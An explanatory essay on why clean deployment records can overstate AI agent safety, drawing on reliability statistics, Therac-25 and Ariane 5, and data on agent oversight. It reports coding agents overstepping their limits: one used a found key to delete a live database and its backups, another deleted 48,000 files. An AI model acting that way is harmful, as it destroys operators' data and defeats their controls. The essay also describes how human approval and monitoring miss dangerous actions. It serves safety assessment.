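# Why incident-free deployment records can mislead about AI agent safety

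## What a clean record consists of

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a similar definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how its customers use agents. The study found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions. Whoever deploys an agent also sets its permissions, which are the things it may do without first getting a person's approval. A coding agent might be allowed to read every file in a project but not change any, or to change files but not publish the result.

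A clean record is a period of deployment with no recorded incident. It is often the most readily available evidence when people decide whether to give an agent wider permissions, which make the agent more useful and its mistakes more harmful. A clean record sometimes does justify wider permissions, but a reliable agent is only one possible explanation for it. The agent may have had easy tasks, permissions too narrow for it to do any damage, or reviewers who caught its mistakes, or it may have done damage that nobody recorded.

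Suppose a company that sells concert tickets keeps its customers' orders in a live database and has a test copy where programmers can try out changes. A coding agent has edited the test copy for six months with no reported incidents, and the company is now considering giving it access to the live database. The agent's record would be clean if it had never deleted anything by mistake, but it would also be clean if the agent had wiped a table every other week and a programmer had reloaded the copy in a few minutes each time without reporting it.

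Something like the bad version of this story happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent was working in the firm's test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage at the firm's cloud provider, Railway, that held the live database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the database and its backups were gone within nine seconds. Railway later restored the data. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours.

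Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. A record can contain only some of those events, so here an incident means an agent-caused harm that somebody noticed and recorded. A harmful attempt is an action by the agent that would cause harm if nothing stopped it. When a safeguard or luck prevents the harm, the attempt is a near miss. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting near misses alongside accidents.

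Shelter is everything outside the agent that keeps the number of incidents low: easy tasks, narrow permissions, reviewers, backups, and sandboxes (closed-off environments where the agent's actions should not affect anything real). Exposure is the amount of activity in which a given kind of incident could have happened. The ticket company's agent has worked for six months, but if its test copy is isolated from the live system, it has had no exposure to the loss of live data.

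### Four factors behind the count

A recorded incident needs a chain of events. A situation must arise in which a wrong action could do serious harm (a dangerous opportunity), the agent must take such an action, nothing must stop it, and somebody must notice the result and write it down. Adding up over all the kinds of situation the agent meets gives

> expected recorded incidents = sum over kinds of situation of (dangerous opportunities) × (chance of a harmful attempt) × (chance nothing stops it) × (chance somebody notices and records the harm)

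Each chance is calculated given that the previous step has happened, so the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent. The sum matters because an agent can be dependable at one kind of work and poor at another, and safeguards and record-keeping also vary by kind of work. If any one of the four factors is close to zero in every kind of situation, the expected count is too.

An agent may have few opportunities to cause harm simply because its work is easy. In software engineering, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a long run of successful executions may mean only that the environment happened to supply a sequence of easy inputs. An assessor needs other evidence to rule that out. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

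Opportunities for failure can also become more frequent while everyone believes conditions have stayed the same. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a Texas hospital that treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first serious accident. A software bug took effect only when the operator edited the settings very quickly, and the operator had become quick through practice.

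The chance of a harmful attempt is the factor people have in mind when they call an agent reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as a measurable property of an agent's behaviour, separate from how often it completes its tasks. Across 15 models, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer to trust with a live database. Its safety score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity when it does, a formula taken from earlier work on risk. A count of incidents leaves out severity, so two agents could each have one incident on record even if one lost its owner an afternoon of work and the other ruined a business.

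Safeguards can hide how often an agent would misbehave without them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) compared agents with and without symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules that software enforces whatever the model decides. Without guardrails, agents broke a requirement that such rules could enforce in between 20% and 78% of task runs. The higher rates came from weaker models and from tasks with an adversary. The guardrails made these violations impossible, which is an excellent reason to use them. But a record that counted only completed violations of these rules would show zero for every guarded model, including those that would have broken a rule in most of their runs without guardrails.

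After the Therac-25 accidents in Texas, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for the fault in an older machine, the Therac-20, which shared some of the software. His centre used the machine for teaching, and its fuses blew whenever new students arrived, sometimes three times in a week. Borger found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug that had killed patients in Texas. These were near misses, because separate hardware circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from switching on. Leveson and Turner called the error there "just a nuisance". The Therac-25 relied largely on software for that protection. Anyone who counted injuries from this bug on the Therac-20 would have found none, but that would have been evidence that the circuits worked, not that the code was safe.

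Test environments can also be less isolated than they appear. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be in one, as was the agent in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The second agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained links to folders elsewhere. It treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. Before that day, an observer who believed the sandbox was sealed would have counted no dangerous opportunities.

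Lastly, harm can happen and leave no trace in the record. There is little evidence of how often this happens with agents, but even hospitals, which have trained staff and formal reporting systems, miss much of the harm that occurs. The inspector general of the US health department traced known cases of patient harm back to the hospitals concerned. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that a common reason for missing events was that staff did not think of them as harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. An earlier report, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that about 14% of harm events reached incident reporting systems. The later study also counted other surveillance systems, so the two figures do not show a trend, but they do show how much the result depends on which systems are counted.

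A clean record can also lead people to discount new incidents, which keeps the record clean. Leveson and Turner recount that a hospital in Yakima asked the maker of the Therac-25 about a patient's strange skin injury. In February 1986 the company replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although there had been. The hospital put the injury down to "cause unknown".

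Of the four factors, only the chance of a harmful attempt describes the agent. The others describe its work, its safeguards and the people watching it, and a change of permissions can quickly alter all three. But an agent's behaviour can affect these factors too. PocketOS's agent got around its safeguards with a key it had found. An agent can also make its harm easier to notice. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026; the title begins "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") describes a developer who connected a coding agent directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command meant to wipe and rebuild a scratch database, but gave it the live one. The command reset all 22 tables, and backups saved only part of the data. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done, whereas an agent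 that kept quiet might have had a cleaner record.

### Two agents with the same clean record

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose two agents have each worked through 10,000 sessions, 100 of which contained a dangerous opportunity. The careful agent makes a harmful attempt in 1 of 1,000 such opportunities, and the error-prone agent in 1 of 10. Safeguards stop 90% of harmful attempts, and people notice half of the harms that get through.

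| | Careful agent | Error-prone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful attempts in 100 opportunities | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected harms, after safeguards stop 90% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected recorded incidents, with half noticed | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a clean record | 0.995 | 0.61 |
| Expected harms in 1,000 opportunities with no safeguards | 1 | 100 |

When incidents are rare and independent and conditions hold steady, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of a clean record is then e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of incidents. For the error-prone agent, λ is 0.5, so the chance is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

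The error-prone agent is a hundred times worse than the careful one, but it still has about a 61% chance of completing 10,000 sessions with a clean record. The careful agent's chance is about 99.5%, so a clean record favours the careful agent by about 1.6 to 1 (0.995 divided by 0.61). A manager who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the agent is the careful one at about 62%, which is a small gain for 10,000 sessions.

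Then the manager widens the permissions. The agent now meets 1,000 dangerous opportunities with no safeguards. The careful agent would cause about 1 harmful event, while the error-prone one would cause about 100. Given a 62% chance that the agent is careful and a 38% chance that it is error-prone, the manager should expect roughly 38 harmful events, nearly all of them from the chance that it is error-prone. This estimate also assumes that the agent errs at the same rate in its new work as in its old, which the manager cannot check from the record.

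Better record-keeping has limited value if it covers only completed harms. If people noticed every harm, the clean record would favour the careful agent by 2.7 to 1. If they noticed only 14%, the share that the older hospital report found, the ratio would be about 1.15 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Counting harmful attempts, including those that safeguards stopped, gives much stronger evidence. The error-prone agent has less than one chance in 30,000 of getting through 100 opportunities without an attempt. If somebody had checked all 100 and found none, the manager could practically rule out that the agent was the error-prone one. The same 10,000 sessions would have been enough to show this, because the safeguards that protected the database had also been collecting evidence of attempts.

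### What the record does support

A clean record is still good evidence about the same system working under the same conditions. In the example, the manager who changes nothing can expect another clean period with a probability of about 85%, up from 80% before the first one. It hardly matters for this forecast whether the agent or its sheltered conditions prevented incidents, since neither will change. The evidence also accumulates, and six clean periods in a row, or 60,000 sessions, would favour the careful agent by about 20 to 1. Statisticians can use such runs to calculate upper bounds on a failure rate, but these bounds also apply only to the conditions of the run.

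Engineers often want to reuse a part that has worked well elsewhere, so they have had to decide what "the same system under the same conditions" means. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out when a good history counts as evidence. The environments must be similar, and typical of the intended use. Every failure must be observable, and all failures and all time in use must be recorded. Without the time in use, nobody knows how much activity a record of zero failures covers. These are ordinary requirements for a statistical sample, and very few informal claims that an agent "has never caused a problem" would meet them.

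Schäbe and Braband illustrate a change in environment with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed in 1996. It reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, and engineers had cut back on testing partly because of that component's history. Ariane 5's flight path involved much greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a value the software could not handle. Schäbe and Braband assume for the sake of argument that the component worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. More such missions would not have revealed the problem, because none of them could have produced that acceleration. A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in use, with their frequencies, and Ariane 4's profile did not include such high acceleration. Moving the ticket company's agent from the test copy to the live database is also a change in environment.

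The system has to stay the same too. Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually has to count as a different one after a bug fix. Replacing the model inside an agent is a much larger change than a bug fix, so by that standard the count of clean sessions restarts at zero with every new model.

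## What zero failures can prove statistically

Even if an agent and its working conditions stay the same, a clean record can only limit how often the agent might be failing. The limit is easy to calculate. Let p be the unknown probability that the agent fails in any one trial, and assume that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A long clean run would be very unlikely if p were large, so anyone who observes one can rule out the larger values. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. To find the largest value that remains, solve

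> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule gives 3% and the exact formula gives 2.95%. After 10,000, both give 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

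The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular system is better than the bound. That chance also depends on how plausible it was, before the tests began, that the system was good.

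### How much clean history rare failures require

Engineers already use this arithmetic for safety-critical software. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lists how much failure-free history existing software would need for each of its four safety integrity levels (Part 7, Annex D). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the list. The figures below are for systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

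| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The counts are 3 or 4.6 divided by the stricter end of each range. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, divide by the looser end and get counts ten times smaller, so a count means little without the failure rate it supports. For software that runs continuously, the strictest level in Annex D requires 3 billion hours without a failure at 95% confidence, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

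*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, or longer if anyone died. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

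By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously without a fatal crash. Under the rule of three, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, which is more than 200 times the rate for human drivers. The test cars also nearly always had a trained operator ready to take over, so this bound applies to the car and operator together. Among human drivers, injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles could be enough to test a claim about injuries. Similarly, an AI agent's record can show that small mishaps are uncommon long before it can show much about the risk of losing a company's live database.

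### Forecasting from a clean run

People deciding about an agent may care less about a bound than about how long the agent will keep working without an incident. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what a clean run contributes to such a forecast. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of getting through t₀ hours without one is e^(−λt₀). To represent an observer who has no idea what λ is, they use a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible.

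After t₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem tells the observer to weight each value of λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance it gave to the clean run. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt) for any given λ, and averaging over all the possible values gives

> ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after six clean months this observer should expect an even chance of another six. The chance of another clean period one tenth as long as the first is about 91%, and the chance of another ten times as long is about 9%.

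The manager in the earlier example could be more confident, at about 85%, because that example allowed for only two kinds of agent, and even the worse one caused few recorded incidents. A flat prior also allows for agents that fail every hour. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it.

So they repeat the calculation for observers with real opinions. If a gamma distribution with parameters a and b describes the observer's starting beliefs, the forecast becomes

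> ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

and setting a = 1 and b = 0 brings back the flat prior. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and engineers have tested it for a thousand. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who ends up satisfied that the system meets this requirement must have started out giving it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The thousand clean hours raised that to 50%. A manager who feels very sure of an agent after a short clean run has likewise got most of that confidence from somewhere else, and it is worth asking where.

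Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. They were correcting readers who thought their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit. Faster computers can now simulate far more operation than was possible in 1993. But as the number of tests grows, doubts about whether the test equipment is realistic and detects every failure become more important.

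### Ten thousand sessions, a hundred opportunities

With an agent, the bound depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If each of the 10,000 clean sessions in the manager's record from the earlier example counts as one, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. That is a valid limit on recorded incidents per session if nothing changes. It does not prove that the agent hardly ever tries to do anything harmful, though the manager might easily read it that way.

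Only 100 of those sessions contained a dangerous opportunity, and with the safeguards and record-keeping in that example, only 5% of harmful attempts (0.1 × 0.5) would have become recorded incidents. Now let p be the chance that the agent makes a harmful attempt when it meets a dangerous opportunity. Each opportunity leads to a recorded incident with probability 0.05p, and the bound comes from

> (1 − 0.05p)^100 = 0.05
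>
> 0.05p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295
>
> p ≈ 0.0295 / 0.05 ≈ 0.59

By the usual 95% standard, the manager cannot rule out an agent that makes a harmful attempt in 59% of its dangerous opportunities. Such an agent would make about 59 attempts, and safeguards would stop about 53 of them. People would notice about 3 of the other 6. With 3 recorded incidents expected, the chance of recording none is still 5%.

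With 58 or fewer dangerous opportunities, the record could not rule out that the agent made a harmful attempt every time. Lowering the upper bound on the rate of harmful attempts to 1%, with the same safeguards and record-keeping, would require about 6,000 opportunities without a recorded incident. At one opportunity per 100 sessions, that is 600,000 sessions. If somebody checked every opportunity for harmful attempts, about 300 opportunities without a harmful attempt would be enough.

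This calculation generously assumes that the manager knows how many dangerous opportunities arose and what share of harmful attempts would have been discovered. Without those two numbers, the manager can calculate the 0.03% but not the 59%.

### Correlated trials

The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and an agent's sessions may be far from independent. Suppose the 10,000 sessions were 200 routine jobs, each repeated 50 times, and that if the agent gets a job right once, it will always get it right. The manager has then seen only 200 informative trials, and the bound on the failure rate per session rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

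Salako and Zhao study correlation with a model that has two unknowns. One is x, the overall probability of failure, and the other is λ, which here means the probability that a failure follows a failure. If the trials are independent, λ equals x. If λ is larger than x, failures tend to cluster together, and so do successes. The chance of n clean trials is

> (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1)

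In the extreme case where λ = 1, the second factor is 1 and the chance is 1 − x, however large n is, because every later trial has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, and the assessor would learn nothing from tests after the first.

Few real systems are so extreme, but an assessor can rarely be certain that there is no correlation. To test how much this doubt matters, Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, a method for calculating the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's assumptions. In one of their examples, the assessor gives a 5% chance to positive correlation and another 5% to negative correlation. As tests without failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands at first rises almost as it would if the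 trials were independent, but later peaks and falls towards zero.

It falls because a sufficiently long clean run is unlikely even for a fairly good system if its trials are independent. A mediocre system with perfectly correlated trials is just as likely to produce a long clean run as a short one, so that explanation becomes more probable as the run grows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that even slight doubt about independence can greatly weaken the evidence. In one example, after 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is certain of independence has a 99% confidence bound of 0.0047% on the probability of failure. An assessor who gives positive correlation a 0.35% chance has a bound of 10%, about 2,000 times higher.

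Confidence does keep growing, however, if the software might be free of faults, because that remains a good explanation for the clean run. Fault-free software may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system. The paper does not expect it in self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning, and the assumption would be hard to defend for an agent built on a language model. A few failures can also help confidence grow in the long run, because a system that has both failed and succeeded cannot have perfectly correlated trials.

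These are worst cases by design, and they are not evidence that clean sessions make an agent more dangerous. But they give assessors a reason to examine the tasks and the method of detecting failures, because more sessions of the same kind cannot show whether the work was easy or failures went unnoticed.

### Changes to the agent or its work

The count of clean sessions restarts with a new model, and may also restart when the agent's instructions or tools change. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating software, is just as strict about Annex D, allowing "no updated versions!"

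A program whose known faults have all been fixed may still be less reliable than one that has never failed. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure to one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had each fault fixed. Neither program has any known defects at the end, but they would expect the second to reveal new ones in its next 10,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often get fixed earliest, so each later repair tends to improve the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only running the system further can give much assurance that it has not.

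The good records of a developer's earlier models can only partly make up for the lack of a record for a new one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar question about software from a development method that has always succeeded before. If an observer starts with no idea how often the method works and then sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five sufficiently reliable models, the chance that the sixth will also be reliable enough is therefore 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure assumes that the sixth model is the same sort of product as the first five.

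The conditions of use have to stay the same too. Littlewood and Strigini note that when engineers speak of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability "working in a particular environment". The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Ladkin and Littlewood go further and require the future distribution of inputs to be identical to the past one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, which the supplier's records leave out because it is not part of normal use. If that combination occasionally occurs in a customer's system, the program will fail there, even though the old and new inputs are otherwise the same. They also describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a signal jammer, the software soon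 stopped working properly.

The textbook chapter concludes that Annex D hardly applies to most software, and that nobody can relax its conditions slightly in exchange for slightly less confidence. This is right for very demanding claims, but a record can still be useful after a small, known change in the agent's work. Suppose that 99% of an agent's new tasks come from the same mix as before, and 1% are of a kind it has never met. If the old bound was 0.03%, the new failure probability is at most about 1.03%, even if the agent fails at every unfamiliar task. That bound is too high to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 tasks, but it is useful to someone who can tolerate a 2% failure rate. It is hard to know, however, that the share of unfamiliar tasks really is 1%.

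### Do these statistics suit software at all?

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because the bound assumes that software has the same chance of success every time it runs, which they argue is usually untrue. One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a stored counter at each run and gives a wrong answer on the 65,536th run, when the counter overflows. After 65,535 clean runs, the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.005%, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February, so it could run without failing from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, a total of 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They also deny that running a million copies for one hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

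All of this could apply to agents. Many agents keep notes or files from one session to the next, so an early mistake can cause trouble much later. And 10,000 ten-minute sessions are poor evidence about an agent meant to run for a week.

The usual defence of using probability for software is older than this objection. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argue that software errors arrive unpredictably because the software's surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order. They accept that software does not wear out and that, in a sense, it is simply correct or incorrect. Daniels and Tudor quote a version of this argument from Ladkin and Littlewood, who say that the uncertainty is about when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. The failures are random to the assessor, even if the program would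 fail in the same way every time under identical circumstances. Language models usually add some randomness because they choose their words partly by chance.

This defence only partly works. Uncertainty about inputs justifies describing failures with probabilities, but it doesn't justify assuming that the probability stays constant from one run to the next. The counter and the leap day violate that assumption. Someone who had watched the calendar program for those four years would have seen 35,040 hours of operation, none of them on a 29 February. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption might hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. Ladkin and Littlewood want assessors to establish that the mathematical model fits before they use it, and to show that they have detected every failure.

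Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on formal proofs about software and on rigorous development standards. They cite nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, and its successor. In that time, they say, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. This is also an argument from a clean record, although a very large one, covering a fleet of 27,000 jets. It also depends on a narrow definition of failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as Daniels and Tudor point out, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini had already answered earlier critics of probability in 2011, arguing that people who prefer other methods still have to argue that those methods lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies.

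Even someone who doubts the assumptions can use the bound as a check on overconfidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, recommends asking whether the evidence would support a claim under ideal conditions, with nothing changing. Suppose a company claims that its agent makes a harmful attempt in fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous opportunities. If people detect every attempt, the company needs about 30,000 opportunities with no recorded incident to support the claim at 95% confidence. If only 5% of attempts would become recorded incidents, it needs about 600,000. A company with 100 such opportunities has far too little evidence, whether or not the assumptions hold for software.

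## How protected deployed agents are, and who gets wider permissions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, the source of the earlier figures on software engineering and irreversible actions, also gives a rough idea of how protected agents are in practice. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from the interface other companies use to build products on Claude.

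About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Irreversible actions were rare, at 0.8%, and much of the work was in software engineering, where people can test an agent's work before relying on it. A typical incident-free record from this period therefore comes from agents working under protected conditions.

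But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the percentages do not show how the categories overlap. The roughly 200,000 calls from agents with no apparent safeguard could include all of those actions or none of them. That overlap matters more than any of the totals for judging how much harm agents could cause.

Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Claude classify each call from its context and score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would do no harm, and 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be working more independently and not just following explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy,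 while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

Someone whose savings were in that cryptocurrency might disagree with the score of 2.2. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level and treats the scores mainly as a way to compare actions. An average can also hide a few disastrous trades among thousands of trivial ones.

The study has other limits, which can bias its results in different directions. A manual check showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see. Claude also could not distinguish real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest groups were probably security evaluations. Sampling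 by tool call gives a lot of weight to agents that take many small steps, so an agent that makes one bank transfer a day hardly appears in the sample compared with one that edits files all afternoon.

People were also less involved when the work was harder. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A company that has watched its agent closely on small jobs may not be able to do the same on large ones.

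Protections vary even more among other companies' agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that browser agents gave users few chances to intervene mid-task. Twelve of the 30 either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. A clean record from one of those twelve would be hard to interpret without some other form of monitoring.

The protection around deployed agents has also changed since the study. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks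 switched off. In August 2026, the company began making auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, the default for most subscribers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. These figures cover one product, so they do not update the 80% and 73% figures, but they suggest that coding agents now get more dangerous work and fewer human checks than they did when many of their incident-free records began.

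### Selection of tasks, users and survivors

Operators usually give agents wider permissions first for tasks where a mistake would matter least. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can edit files in a user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or to submit a computation. The operators have not moved any class of action to full autonomy.

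Individual users make similar choices. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode to check every call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. This is sensible, but it means that the sessions with the widest permissions contain the safest work. Those sessions could have fewer incidents than the supervised ones even if removing supervision made every task more dangerous. Statistical methods can correct for some of this if someone recorded what kind of task each session involved.

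Users also choose when to stop approving each action. In the February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, since new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

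Many people probably do learn to work this way, but the users with 750 sessions are not the same group as the users with 50. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

An invented example shows that selection could produce the whole increase. Of 1,000 new users, 750 are cautious and use full auto-approval in 10% of their sessions, while 250 are trusting and use it in 50%, so the average is 20%. By 750 sessions, only 50 cautious users and 150 trusting ones remain. The average is now 40%, although no user has changed their habits.

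Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would remove the effect of users leaving, but other explanations would remain. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's default settings required manual approval at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

Departures matter in another way if bad experiences cause them, but there is only indirect evidence that they do. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Trouble included errors, failed tests and frustrated users, and people who abandon a session may still keep using the product. Still, people who lost important files are probably less likely to keep using it than people who did not.

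Suppose an agent causes a noticeable incident in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and everyone who experiences one quits. Of 1,000 new users, about 472 will reach 750 sessions, together completing 354,000 sessions without an incident. Applied to those sessions, the rule of three would put the agent's incident rate below 0.00085% per session, although the true rate is 0.1%, more than a hundred times higher. The formula is sound, but the sample excludes everyone who had an incident and quit.

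Now that auto mode is the default, people get it without asking, which removes some selection by users and should make future records more representative. Earlier records are limited as evidence about this wider use because they came from people who had opted in, on tasks they thought suitable.

### How much the safeguards stop

The 80% figure counts agents that seem to have a safeguard, but does not measure how well the safeguards work. Human approval is the most familiar safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

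Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous prompts only if they know which prompts are dangerous. In a study Anthropic commissioned, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less about a test environment than they would about their own code.

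*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action still approved about 40% of those seven. They had judged some example actions beforehand, which may have made them more alert than usual.

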